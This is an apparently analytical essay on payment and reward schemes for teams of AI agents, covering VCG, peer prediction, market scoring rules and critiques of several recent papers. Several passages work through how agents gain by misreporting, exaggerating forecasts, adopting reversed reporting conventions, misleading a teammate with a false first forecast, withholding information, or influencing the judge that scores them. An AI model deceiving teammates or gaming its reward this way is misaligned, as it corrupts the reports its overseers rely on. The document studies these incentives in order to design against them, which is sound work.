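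The job example shows why. With B's and C's reports fixed, A's charge can depend only on which job it gets, because otherwise A would send whichever report got it that job at the lower charge. A's best partner is C if A debugs, since C would earn 3 from translation, and B if A translates, since B would earn 7 from debugging. Total profit is therefore higher with A debugging if A would earn over 4 more from debugging than from translation. An honest A will want the right job in every case only if the charge for debugging is exactly 4 more than the charge for translation, as it is under the VCG charges of 7 and 3. If the gap were only 2, an A that would earn 3 more from debugging than from translation would try to get the debugging job, although the team would do better with A translating.

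This reasoning needs values that can lie arbitrarily close to the switching point. Brown University's *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism* (2020) gives a counterexample with a single item and whole-number values. Truth is still a dominant strategy there if a sole highest bidder pays the second-highest bid plus one half and tied winners pay their own bids. Holmström shows that uniqueness holds far more widely than Laffont and Green had proved, including whenever every mixture of two allowed sets of values is also allowed. Restricting the preferences that agents may report is therefore seldom enough to give the designer a new rule.

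Holmström calls this a negative result because Groves payments need not sum to zero. In the job example, the agents earn 13 in profit and pay 9 of it to the platform. *A System for Distributed Mechanisms* (2007) defines a budget-balanced mechanism as one whose payments sum to zero, so that no money enters or leaves the group.

Returning the 9 to the agents in equal shares of 3 gives them a new reason to lie. If A reports a debugging profit of 9.9, the assignment and A's own charge stay the same, but B's charge rises from 6 to 6.9 because the others now appear able to earn 12.9 without B. The pool grows to 9.9, and A's refund rises from 3 to 3.3.

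No choice of baselines solves the problem in general. Take two agents who want the same job, and suppose that each values it at some number *a* or *b* between 0 and 1. The efficient total is max(*a*, *b*). Under a Groves rule, the two payments add up to this total minus *h₁*(*b*) and *h₂*(*a*), so a balanced budget requires

max(a, b) = h₁(b) + h₂(a)

for every pair of values. If the right-hand side is correct, then max(1, 1) + max(0, 0) must equal max(1, 0) + max(0, 1), because both sums contain the same four baseline terms. But the first sum is 1 and the second is 2.

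A designer can still return part of the money. *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2008) discusses the Bailey-Cavallo mechanism, which gives each agent a refund that depends only on the other agents' reports, so the refund doesn't change that agent's incentives. Holmström also points out that requiring truth-telling to be only an equilibrium, instead of a dominant strategy, can avoid some of the drawbacks.

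When agents have different owners, these payments are real money, and the owners may object to losing 9 out of 13. Whoever collects the surplus also gains from setting the agents against one another. If a team's organiser instead pays each owner its agent's marginal contribution directly, the organiser can owe more than the team earns. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, three agents together produce 14, and removing each one in turn leaves pairs that produce 8, 8 and 11. The marginal contributions are therefore 6, 6 and 3, so the organiser would owe 15 out of an income of 14.

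Training rewards avoid the budget problem because they are only numbers, but the problem returns if the reward is something scarce, such as computing time that the agents can use.

### When effort is hidden too

So far, the only hidden information has been what each agent would gain. If agents also choose how hard to work after the decision, the choice of scheme matters more. According to *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard*, when managers don't dislike effort, honesty is a dominant strategy under the Groves scheme and a Nash equilibrium under profit-sharing. When they do dislike effort, honesty is no longer generally an equilibrium under profit-sharing, which may encourage a manager to misinform headquarters in order to receive less capital and do less work.

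Suppose some capital would earn 8 in a manager's division, but only if the manager puts in effort that costs the manager 3. It would earn 4 in another division with no extra effort. The firm should prefer the first use, which yields 8 − 3 = 5 after counting the effort. If the manager receives a quarter of all profits, reporting honestly and doing the work brings the manager 2 − 3 = −1, while reporting honestly and not doing the work brings 0. Understating the division's prospects sends the capital to the other division and brings the manager a quarter of 4, which is 1, so the manager lies to avoid the work.

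Under the Groves scheme, the manager keeps the whole 8 and bears the whole cost of the effort, which leaves a payoff of 5. Sending the capital elsewhere would bring the manager 4, the other division's profit. The manager now does best by both reporting honestly and working hard. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* proves that the Groves scheme keeps its dominant-strategy equilibrium in this setting when it is reinterpreted so that headquarters in effect treats managers' effort as a cost to the firm. The proof covers a deterministic firm, where chance plays no part in profits.

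Profit-sharing causes trouble in this example because the manager receives only a fraction of the firm's profit. A manager who received all of it as a shared reward would also get 5 from honesty and 4 from the lie.

### Preferences that depend on the prompt

A recent objection is that language models have no fixed preferences to report. The same model may prefer different decisions under different prompts. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), presents a theorem that VCG fails for such agents, because some assignment of prompts always lets at least one agent profit by lying.

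In Guo's proof, an agent's actual prompt makes it value decision *a* more than decision *a′* by some amount *D*. Another prompt would make it prefer *a′*. The agent lies by reporting the values it would have had under the other prompt, so that the aggregator switches from *a* to *a′*. Guo correctly judges both the honest report and the lie by the agent's actual values.

Guo's payment has the wrong sign. It charges the agent the others' welfare under the chosen decision minus what their welfare would have been without the agent, whereas the VCG charge subtracts the first from the second. With the sign reversed, an agent pays less when a decision harms the others, so it can gain by lying even if its preferences never change.

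Let *α* be the amount by which the other agents together prefer *a* to *a′*. The agent's gain from the lie is then

- α − D with Guo's payment, which is positive whenever α is larger than D;
- −(α + D) with the VCG payment.

The aggregator chose *a* when everyone was honest, so *α* + *D* cannot be negative, and the liar never gains under VCG. If *D* is 1 and *α* is 2, the liar gains 1 under Guo's payment but loses 3 under the correct payment. The theorem's proof therefore fails. The standard guarantee holds separately for each prompt, as long as the prompt does not change between the report and the payoff.

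An honest report can leave an agent worse off if a new prompt changes its values afterward. Suppose agent A honestly reports profits of 9 and 6, gets the translation job and pays 3. A new prompt then leads it to value translation at only 2, leaving it with −1. Had it reported 2 for translation, it would have received the debugging job and kept 2. The dominance proof doesn't cover this case because the reported values are no longer the values that determine the payoff. Economists have extended VCG to preferences that change over time, and *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists the dynamic pivot mechanism among these extensions. This mechanism collects new reports as values change and pays each agent its marginal contribution in each period.

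It also matters whose preferences the mechanism is meant to serve. If A works for a company, the company's profit from translation doesn't depend on the wording of A's prompt. A prompt that leads A to misstate that profit is a mistake by the company's agent, and under VCG it can only hurt the company. Guo estimated that such reversals occur at rates between 1.5 and 3.1 percent for four older models, including GPT-4, which suggests that they may be uncommon in well-designed mechanisms.

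An agent may also fail to recognise its dominant strategy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested language models in a VCG auction and found that whether they bid truthfully depended on the model. Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, in which the worst outcome of honesty at each step is at least as good as the best outcome of lying. A rising-price auction for one item has this property, because a bidder only has to decide whether to stay in at the current price. A sealed-bid auction doesn't, so a bidder has to work through what the others might have bid to see that bidding truthfully is safe.

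## Does the guarantee hold when agents have evidence about a shared fact?

VCG payments make honesty a dominant strategy when each agent's private signal is about its own gains. But evidence about a shared fact changes which decision every agent should prefer. If one agent's test indicates that a component is faulty, its teammates also have more reason to want it declared faulty. With such evidence, honesty can still be each agent's best choice, but only if its teammates are honest too and the aggregator uses the reports well.

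### Why honesty stops being dominant

Radner and Williams (1988) worked out how far the dominant-strategy guarantee extends in *Informational Externalities and the Scope of Efficient Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*. As Maskin explains their result, the guarantee survives common values if agent *i*'s value for decision *d*, when the agents' signals are *s*, is the sum of two terms:

vᵢ(d, s) = wᵢ(d, sᵢ) + zᵢ(s)

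The first term depends on the decision and the agent's own signal, while the second can depend on everyone's signals but not on the decision. Other agents' evidence can therefore change how well off an agent is, but not which decision it prefers.

In the example with two jobs, suppose B knows whether A will get a bonus of 2 for whichever job it does. The bonus affects A's profit but not its choice between the jobs, so the condition holds. If B instead knows that the code is harder to debug than it looks, that difficulty makes debugging less attractive to A, and the condition fails.

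When the condition holds, the designer can compute VCG payments from the first terms alone. No report changes *zᵢ*(*s*), so the earlier proof still works. Maskin also proves the converse for smooth payoffs. A dominant strategy has to be best whatever the other agents know and whatever they report. If their reports stay fixed while what they know changes, the agent's possible reports still lead to the same decisions and payments, so the same report can remain best only if the agent's preferences between decisions stay the same.

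The component example fails this condition. Take the three agents with 80 percent accurate tests and a majority vote, and suppose they receive the shared reward. When the other two reports disagree, agent A's report settles the call. Let *t* be any extra payment A gets in that situation for reporting "faulty" instead of "safe", and consider two cases:

- A's test indicates a fault, but both teammates' tests indicated "safe" and one of them misreported. The component is faulty with probability 0.2, so an honest report lowers A's expected score from 0.8 to 0.2. Honesty is best only if *t* is at least 0.6.
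- A's test indicates "safe", but both teammates' tests indicated a fault and one of them misreported. The component is faulty with probability 0.8, so honesty again costs A 0.6. It is best only if *t* is −0.6 or lower.

A sees the same reports in both cases, so *t* must be the same, and no number satisfies both requirements. A designer who bases payments on the reports alone therefore cannot make honesty a dominant strategy here.

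### Honest teammates and a suitable aggregator

A weaker guarantee remains. Suppose every agent receives the team's result, the other agents are honest, and the aggregator always picks the decision *d\**(*s*) with the best expected result given the reports. If agent *i* reports *r* instead of its true signal, the aggregator picks *d\**(*r*, *s₋ᵢ*). That decision was also available when the agent told the truth, and the aggregator chose one at least as good:

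E[G(d*(r, s₋ᵢ)) | s] ≤ E[G(d*(s)) | s]

Lying therefore cannot raise the agent's expected reward, whatever combination of signals the agents receive. Even after learning everything its teammates knew, an honest agent could not have done better by lying. The same is true under a difference reward.

This argument depends on the teammates being honest. Suppose agents A and B have tests that are right 80 percent of the time, and C's test is right 90 percent of the time. If all three report honestly, majority voting is the best rule, because two agreeing tests from A and B outweigh C's. But suppose B always reports "faulty". Then A's report matters only when C reports "safe", and C's test is more accurate than A's, so A should report "safe" even if its own test indicates a fault. By always reporting "safe", A leaves every decision to C and raises the team's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. On average,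 this raises both the shared reward and A's difference reward.

The problem can also lie in the aggregator when everyone is honest. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) examines the theorem that a majority is more likely than any single person to choose the better of two options. Most proofs assumed that people vote sincerely, for the option their own signal favours. In the paper's model, sincere voting by everyone is not a Nash equilibrium, even though all voters want the better option.

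This is because a vote changes the outcome only when the other votes are evenly split, and a rational voter considers what that split implies. Suppose only 10 percent of components are faulty, and three agents with 80 percent accurate tests vote by majority. When A's teammates disagree, their tests cancel out, so A has only its own test and the knowledge that faults are rare. If A's test indicates a fault, the probability of a fault is still only 0.31, so A should report "safe".

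Honest voting gives this team an accuracy of 0.896. If A always reports "safe" while the others stay honest, accuracy rises to 0.928. If the designer changes the rule so that the team calls a component faulty only when all three agents report a fault, honest reports give an accuracy of 0.944, and no agent gains by lying. The designer should therefore change the rule in this case rather than increase the reward for honesty.

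### What a lie costs under each reward

Now return to components that are equally likely to be safe or faulty, with three independent tests and a majority vote. One agent lies by always reporting the opposite of its test result. The team is then correct if both honest agents are right, or if exactly one is right and the liar's test was wrong:

0.64 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.704

The table compares this liar with an honest agent and one that reports at random. The other two agents are honest in each case, and the baseline is their accuracy without the third agent, which is 0.8.

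| What the agent reports | Team accuracy and shared reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| Its test result | 0.896 | 0.096 |
| A random answer | 0.800 | 0 |
| The opposite of its test result | 0.704 | −0.096 |

Lying lowers the agent's payoff by 0.192 under either reward, so subtracting the baseline adds no incentive for honesty. A side payment of 0.2 for lying would outweigh the loss in both cases. Doubling the reward, by contrast, would raise the loss to 0.384.

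The baseline makes the liar easier to detect. An average shared reward of 0.704 could come from a moderately good team, while a negative average difference reward means the agent makes the team worse. The baseline also makes it easier for an agent to learn by trial and error that lying lowers its reward.

### Reports with no meaning or the opposite meaning

Even if honesty is an equilibrium, the agents may reach a different one. Suppose the aggregator is a model that learns how to interpret the reports. If all the agents report at random, the model learns to ignore them. One agent switching to the truth then has no effect on the model's output, so no agent has a reason to switch, and the team's accuracy stays at 0.5.

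The agents could also settle on a reversed convention, reporting "safe" when their tests indicate a fault and "faulty" when they don't. A model that has learned this convention reverses the reports and gets the usual accuracy of 0.896. If one agent starts reporting truthfully, the model still reverses its reports, and accuracy falls to 0.704. The agent loses 0.192 by becoming honest, the same amount the liar lost before.

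Reversed reports still contain all the information. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proves that reports are as useful as possible for every decision problem exactly when each agent observes its signal and relabels it one-to-one. Telling the truth is one such relabelling, so a designer who looks only at results can't distinguish it from a consistent code. The difference matters when a person reads the reports, or when a new agent joins the team and interprets them literally.

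A fixed aggregator removes the reversed equilibrium in the three-test example. If a plain majority vote counts reversed reports without correcting for the reversal, accuracy is 0.104. One agent can raise it to 0.296 by switching to honest reporting.

However, this repair can fail when signals are useful only together. Della Penna (2024), in *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models*, describes a fact that is true exactly when two hidden variables, X and Y, differ. Three agents have clues about X and three about Y, and a language model combines their reports. If all six agents reverse their reports, the model's estimates of X and Y both flip, but its answer about whether they differ stays the same. An agent that then switches to the truth makes the team's answers worse.

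Della Penna proves that honesty is an equilibrium if the language model is accurate enough and the agents' information overlaps enough for the model to expose lies. In the proof for observable outcomes, every agent is paid more when the model's forecasting error is smaller, which is a form of shared reward. But the overlap condition is that a lie increases the expected error when the other agents are honest, which is nearly the conclusion itself.

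Economists often rule out unwanted equilibria by adding requirements to the definition of equilibrium. Maskin points out that a stricter definition can let a designer achieve more, because Nash equilibria usually exist and the difficulty is having too many. For language models, the starting point of training probably matters too. A model that has learned from human writing already uses "safe" and "faulty" in their ordinary senses, so a truthful convention should be easier to reach than one that swaps their meanings.

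### Does marginal pay make forecasts honest?

Forecasting models report probabilities instead of yes-or-no calls, which gives them more ways to misreport. A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so that events it considers 30 percent likely happen 30 percent of the time. In *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, Wang (2026) argues that rewarding each model for its own accuracy can make the team's forecast worse, and that rewarding models for their marginal contributions makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy.

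In Wang's simulations, the aggregator averages the models' probabilities and predicts the event if the average exceeds a threshold. One reward rule gives a model a higher reward for a lower Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The other rule gives each model leave-one-out credit, which Wang calls VCG.

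The main simulation has five models whose beliefs have a correlation of 0.5. The event happens 30 percent of the time, and the threshold is 0.3. The team misses 2.8 percent of events when the models report their beliefs directly, but 20.3 percent when they make the reports that Wang calculates to be best under the Brier score. Wang reports no such increase under marginal pay.

The explanation for the Brier result is inconsistent. Wang defines a model's belief as the event's probability given that model's signal, but then assumes that the event's true probability is the average of all the models' beliefs. With two models, the event's probability given the first model's belief *b₁* becomes

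½(b₁ + E[b₂ | b₁])

which generally differs from *b₁*. A belief that differs from the event's true probability in this way isn't calibrated, and the Brier score rewards the model for correcting it. The correction doesn't lower reports on average either, because both terms in the brackets average to the event's overall frequency. Wang reports an average bias of −0.375, but reports that average 0.3 to begin with cannot fall that far without going below zero.

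Wang's proof that marginal pay makes truthfulness a dominant strategy also has a gap. Wang correctly notes that a model cannot change its own baseline, so its pay is highest when the team does as well as possible. Wang then asserts that the team does best when the model is truthful, but this depends on how the reports are aggregated, and averaging them is often a poor method.

Suppose three models have equal weight and the threshold is 0.5. Two report 0.30 and 0.22, while the third believes the event has a probability of 0.95. If the third model reports honestly, the average is 0.49 and the team predicts that the event won't happen. If it reports 1.0 instead, the average is 0.507 and the team predicts that the event will happen. Given the third model's belief, this raises the chance of a correct prediction from 0.05 to 0.95. The baseline is 0.05 in both cases, so the model's expected difference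 reward rises from 0 to 0.9, and truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy.

Exaggerating can be the right choice here even if the other two models are honest. If the event starts at even odds and the three signals are independent given the outcome, the combined odds are the product of the odds each model reports:

19 × 0.43 × 0.28 ≈ 2.3

This corresponds to a probability of 0.70, so the team should predict the event. Averaging gives the wrong answer because it doesn't accumulate independent evidence. An aggregator that multiplies the odds would predict the event from honest reports, so the third model would have no need to exaggerate. In one of Wang's tests, combining odds this way gave a calibration error of 0.130, compared with 0.161 for averaging.

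Some of Wang's own experiments also cast doubt on whether truthful reporting is dominant. Misreporting produced a gain under marginal pay in 10 of 100 trials, which Wang attributes to sampling error. When simulated agents adjusted their reports to one another for 20 rounds, missed events rose to 8.9 times the honest level under marginal pay, compared with 19.2 times under the Brier score. Wang attributes this to 20 rounds being too few for the agents to converge. But if truthful reporting were dominant, it would be a best reply from the first round, and an agent choosing best replies could abandon it only for a report that paid equally well.

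Wang's tests on real data use marginal contributions mainly to set each model's weight. One test combined four conventional classifiers with four differently prompted versions of the language model DeepSeek V4-Pro to detect network intrusions. Compared with a simple average, this weighting reduced the share of missed intrusions from 38.6 to 29.6 percent but raised the false-alarm rate from 5.2 to 13.1 percent. Marginal credit can evidently identify models whose errors complement one another, but these models were not choosing their reports to earn a reward, so the test provides little evidence about honesty.

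### Paying after the facts are known

Difference rewards have an advantage over VCG payments here because they use a measured result. Without later measurements, even a truthful equilibrium is hard to achieve if agents have different interests. *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* proves that efficient decisions are compatible with honest reports only if a signal's effect on an agent's own interests matches its effect on the group's interests in a particular way. When signals have several dimensions, this condition holds only in special cases, such as private values. The problem does not arise in a team whose members all receive the same result.

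*Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that have both preferences and evidence. In its main example, two agents must choose a number *x*. Agent *i* wants *x* to equal *ω* + *θᵢ*, and its loss is the square of the difference between them. Here *ω* is an unknown fact and *θᵢ* is the agent's private bias. For example, *x* could be a project's budget and *ω* the amount the project needs. The best compromise is the team's estimate of *ω* plus the average of the two biases.

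An agent that wants a larger budget can admit its bias or present that bias as evidence that the project needs more, and both reports can raise the budget by the same amount. Bergemann and colleagues prove that no payment based only on messages can keep agents honest about both their biases and their evidence, because the payments needed for one conflict with those needed for the other.

Their solution is to decide from the reports but wait for data about *ω* before paying. Each agent then receives a VCG payment calculated with the actual value of *ω* and the preferences the others reported. If the designer eventually observes *ω* exactly, honesty is a posterior equilibrium but not a dominant strategy. Honesty is best for each agent when the others are honest, even if the agent knows the others' private information.

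In the budget example, with the agents' errors independent, agent 1's expected payment is

(E[ω | s₁, s₂] − E[ω | s₂])² − (θ₁ − θ₂)²/4

Suppose agent 2's evidence alone suggests a budget of 20, and both agents' evidence together suggests 23. Agent 1 expects to earn 9 for improving the estimate. If the agents' biases differ by 4, agent 1 pays 4 for pulling the budget toward its own preference, for a net payment of 5. If the biases are equal, agent 1's payment is leave-one-out credit for reducing agent 2's squared error.

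The later data can be imperfect. Bergemann and colleagues show that an unbiased estimate of the fact is enough if every payoff is linear in that fact. For more general payoffs that meet certain smoothness conditions, the possible gain from lying shrinks to zero as the designer collects more data.

The component score is linear if a faulty component counts as 1 and a safe one as 0. Suppose the only later evidence is an inspection that flags every faulty component but also 30 percent of safe ones. If the designer treats the inspection as the truth, agents will prefer a call of "faulty" whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 0.29, instead of 0.5. The designer can correct this by counting a flagged component as 1 and an unflagged one as −0.43. These values average 1 for faulty components and 0 for safe ones, so honest reporting is an equilibrium again.

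In an earlier mechanism by Claudio Mezzetti (2004), the agents supply the missing data. They first report their signals, which the designer uses to make a decision, and later report how much they gained from it. The designer uses the second reports to calculate payments. As Bergemann and colleagues point out, this requires agents to observe their own gains. An agent's second report also doesn't affect its own payment, so the agent is indifferent about what it says, and the mechanism relies on it to tell the truth anyway.

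The agent must not be able to manipulate any evidence the designer uses. Manipulation is a particular risk when a language model judges the agent's work after reading the agent's own account of it. Della Penna (2026) proposes in *Beyond Self-Resolution* that an adviser's report may influence the decision but not the label used to score that adviser. The label could come from a hidden test, a later audit or other agents' reports.

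Della Penna also calculates how much the advantage of honesty over lying can shrink when an agent's report influences the label. If *L* is the most that a change in the label can change the payment, and *ε* measures how far the report can shift the label's probabilities, the advantage falls by at most 2*Lε*. In the component example, the advantage is 0.192 and *L* is 1. If the agent can shift the label's probabilities by 0.05, the advantage falls by at most 0.1, leaving at least 0.092 to outweigh any outside interest in the decision.

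Raising the payment increases both the advantage of honesty and the reward for influencing the judge. Higher pay can therefore overcome an agent's outside interest, but it can't make up for a judge that the agent influences too easily. In that case, the designer needs a more independent judge. Della Penna leaves collusion and correlated errors among advisers as separate problems.

Messages alone can still work when each agent knows little that the others don't. Richard McLean and Andrew Postlewaite define an agent's informational size as how much its signal changes the group's beliefs once everyone else's signals are known. If 100 honest agents have already tested a component, one more test will hardly change the probability of a fault, so the agent that ran it has little influence over the decision. Bergemann and colleagues describe McLean and Postlewaite's proof that a version of VCG makes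 honesty a posterior equilibrium when informational size is zero, and an approximate one when it is small. This result helps least when only one agent has read an important file, because that agent's informational size is large.

### When nobody learns the answer

When the designer never finds out whether the component was faulty, peer prediction pays agents by comparing their reports with one another. Paying them simply to agree would give them a reason to ignore their tests. Two honest agents with 80 percent accurate tests agree 68 percent of the time, but they could agree every time by always reporting "faulty".

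*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies correlated agreement, a rule that fixes this problem. An agent earns 1 if its report matches its peer's report on the same component, and loses 1 if it matches the peer's report on a different component. An agent that always gives the same answer therefore earns nothing. The table shows the average payments when components are equally likely to be safe or faulty.

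| Agent's reports | Peer's reports | Agreement on the same component | Agreement across components | Agent's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Reversed | Honest | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Reversed | Reversed | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always "faulty" | Always "faulty" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but it gives agents no more reward than they would get if they all reversed their reports. Han and colleagues note that no peer prediction method can rule out such relabelling without prior information about the answers. Feng and colleagues point out that knowing which answer is more common can be enough. If faults are rare, for instance, reversed reports would describe most components as faulty, which the designer would notice. If faulty and working components are equally common, the designer can't detect the reversal this way,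 but could still detect it by checking a few components directly.

The usual theory assumes that each agent applies the same strategy to every task, which excludes agents that learn as they go. Feng and colleagues study no-regret agents, which in the long run do about as well on average as they would have with the best fixed strategy. They prove that no payment rule based on a limited number of recent reports can guarantee honesty for all such agents, because the agents can settle on a sequence of answers unrelated to their signals. They also prove that two agents under the correlated agreement mechanism converge either to honesty or to both reversing their signals, if they use certain algorithms that choose strategies by the rewards each strategy has accumulated.

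Han and colleagues propose a payment rule that learns how the agents' observations are related. Its early estimates are rough, so it first pays more than necessary to keep agents honest, then lowers the payments as the estimates improve. With high probability, working and reporting honestly remains each agent's best choice when the others do the same. But the proof assumes that agents care only about their reward in the current round. An agent that plans ahead might misreport now to change what the designer learns and raise its own later payments.

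*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies peer prediction to language models. One model answers questions, and several others judge whether each answer is correct. For each pair of judges, the designer divides the questions into two groups and makes a 2-by-2 table for each group, counting how often each combination of judgments occurs. The designer then multiplies the two tables' determinants, and a judge's reward is the sum of these products over all its peers. A determinant is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other, so it is zero when a judge always gives the same judgment.

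In the component example, two honest agents have a probability of 0.34 for each way of agreeing and 0.16 for each way of disagreeing, so the determinant is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. If one agent reverses all its reports, the determinant becomes −0.09 in both groups, but their product is unchanged. That agent therefore earns the same expected payment as before, whereas under correlated agreement it would have lost money. Chen and colleagues describe truth as dominant, but they prove only that no strategy pays more than truth. To keep judges from drifting toward reversed answers, they restrict training to behaviour close to a truthful starting point.

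The experiments used three judges with about 7 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. The judges' majority vote was right on 87.0 percent of the ARC-Challenge science questions, compared with 78.0 percent for the best alternative method. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, accuracy rose from 60.0 to 70.7 percent. On the much harder GPQA questions, it rose from 18.1 to 22.5 percent, still below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

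These gains show that the procedure improved the answers, but not necessarily that it made the judges more honest. A judge can honestly report a mistaken belief, and the experiments did not measure what the judges believed before reporting. On ARC-Challenge, one judge's accuracy rose from 57.2 to 86.2 percent, and all three judges ended within about 1 percentage point of one another. A weak judge that learned to follow better-informed peers would produce the same pattern.

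The theory also assumes that the questions are similar, that each judge uses one strategy throughout, and that the judges' errors are independent given the right answer. Chen and colleagues defend the last assumption by noting that the judges run separately, but models that run separately can still have learned the same misconception from similar training data. Peer prediction would then reward them for agreeing on a shared error.

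## When does marginal pay reward withholding or delay?

Under most of the payment rules described so far, each agent reports once and the rewards are then calculated. Agents on a team usually take turns speaking, read one another's messages and choose when to speak. An agent can therefore gain by waiting, telling only some teammates or withholding bad news, without sending a false report.

### Paying for each improvement to a forecast

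Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a payment rule for reports that arrive one at a time. The team keeps a public forecast, such as the probability that a component is faulty, and any agent may replace it with a new one. When the outcome *x* is known, an agent that changed the forecast from *p* to *p′* receives

s(p′, x) − s(p, x)

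where *s* is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an agent expects the highest score when it states the probability it believes. The Brier score with its sign reversed is a proper scoring rule. So is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened.

This market scoring rule is a difference reward paid in sequence. Its baseline is the score of the previous forecast, so it compares an agent only with those who spoke earlier, whereas leave-one-out credit compares it with everyone else. Each agent's baseline is also the score its predecessor was paid for, so the intermediate terms cancel and the payments for *T* reports add up to

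s(p_T, x) − s(p₀, x)

The designer therefore pays only for the total improvement from the first forecast to the last, however many agents contributed.

Conitzer's *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* studies a version in which each agent reports its information once, in a fixed order, and the aggregator computes the forecasts. Honesty is then best for each agent if the others are honest, because an agent's report can't change the forecast that came before it. If an agent reports twice, however, its first report influences what its teammates do next, and their forecast becomes the baseline for its second report. The proof that difference rewards are aligned no longer covers this case.

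An example adapted from Conitzer shows how an agent could exploit this. A component is faulty exactly when agent A's bit differs from agent B's. A's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, while B's is 1 with probability 0.51. If A holds a 0, its honest forecast of a fault is 0.51. B can work out A's bit from that forecast and then knows whether the component is faulty. Suppose A forecasts 0.49 instead. B wrongly concludes that A holds a 1 and moves the forecast to 0 or 1, whichever is wrong. A then corrects it. Under the Brier score, A loses 0.0003 on average with its first report and earns 1 with its second, whereas honest reporting would have earned it about 0.0001.

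The trick works only while B trusts A. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) cites a result that agents in one restricted setting never mislead one another in equilibrium. Withholding is a more persistent problem because it can raise an agent's reward even when everyone expects it.

### When waiting pays

Whether an agent gains by waiting depends on how its information combines with what others know. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, define the value of a signal *A* as the expected score of someone who sees it and then makes the best decision:

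V(A) = E[ max over d of E[u(d, e) | A] ]

Here *u*(*d*, *e*) is the score of decision *d* when the truth is *e*. To someone who already knows *A*, a further signal *B* is worth *V*(*A*, *B*) − *V*(*A*). Signals are informational substitutes if this extra value never rises as the person learns more, and informational complements if it never falls. In symbols, substitutes satisfy

V(A′, B) − V(A′) ≥ V(A, B) − V(A)

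where *A* and *B* may each combine several agents' signals, and *A′* is a less informative version of *A* that keeps anything *A* and *B* have in common. Complements satisfy the reverse inequality.

The definition has weak, moderate and strong forms, depending on which versions *A′* it covers. The weak form covers only versions that leave out whole signals. The moderate form also covers summaries, such as reporting "high" instead of a number, and the strong form adds random noise. The strong form matters most for strategic agents, since they can summarise what they know or add noise to it before reporting.

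Chen and Waggoner illustrate substitutes and complements with the decision whether to carry an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the sky are substitutes, because each is worth less once you have the other. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together.

Their main theorems concern a market scoring rule in which agents take turns in a known order and each may have several turns. They assume that different combinations of signals lead to different forecasts, so agents can infer one another's information.

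- If the signals are strong substitutes, with strict inequalities, every equilibrium has immediate disclosure. Each agent reveals everything before the next newcomer's first turn.
- If the signals are strong complements, again with strict inequalities, every equilibrium has maximal delay. Each agent reveals nothing until the agents whose last turns come earlier have finished. This theorem uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which excludes threats that an agent would not carry out.
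- If the signals are not strong substitutes, some division of the signals among agents and some order of turns rules out an equilibrium with immediate disclosure. If they are not strong complements, some arrangement likewise rules out maximal delay.

The reason is easiest to see when A speaks first and third and B speaks second. All the information is public by the end, so the two agents' payments add up to *V*(*A*, *B*) minus the value of deciding with no information. B does best to report honestly at its only turn. If A has revealed *A′* by then, B earns *V*(*A′*, *B*) − *V*(*A′*), and A gets the rest. A therefore wants B's signal to add as little value as possible when B reports it, which happens after A has revealed everything if the signals are substitutes and when A has revealed nothing if they are complements.

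Chen and Waggoner apply the same reasoning to a model of a question-and-answer forum in which each participant posts once and chooses when. If the chance of winning is proportional to what an answer adds to those already posted, the dominant strategy is to post as early as possible with substitutes and to wait with complements.

The scoring rule also matters. The next table shows what each of three independent tests adds when each is right 80 percent of the time and a fault is present half the time. Logarithms are base 2.

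| Test | Added accuracy | Added logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.300 | 0.278 |
| Second | 0 | 0.182 |
| Third | 0.096 | 0.133 |

If the team scores only whether its call is correct, the third test adds more than the second, so the tests are not substitutes and an agent would rather report third than second. Under the logarithmic score, each test adds less than the one before. Chen and Waggoner prove that signals are always strong substitutes under this score if they are independent given the truth, as these tests are. A designer can therefore encourage early disclosure here by rewarding better probabilities instead of correct calls.

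The Brier score offers no such guarantee. If only 10 percent of components are faulty, the first test lowers the expected squared error by 0.015 and the second by 0.019. One alarm still leaves a fault unlikely, but two raise its probability to 0.64. With the same tests and fault rate, the first test improves the expected logarithmic score by 0.105 and the second by 0.085.

Independence given the truth differs from unconditional independence, where one signal gives no information about another. Unconditionally independent signals are complements under both the logarithmic and the Brier score, so agents that investigate unrelated causes of a failure may have a reason to wait for one another.

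### Two bits that are useful only together

Suppose A and B each hold a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the component is faulty exactly when the bits differ. One bit alone leaves the chance of a fault at one half, while both together show whether the component is faulty. If a correct call scores 1, a market scoring rule gives the first speaker a reward of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the second a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so each agent waits for the other to speak first.

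The team may never get the answer. The agent whose last turn comes earlier earns nothing by speaking, so it stays silent if sending a message lowers its payoff at all. The other agent's bit is then worthless too, and the team's accuracy stays at 0.5 even though its members jointly know the answer.

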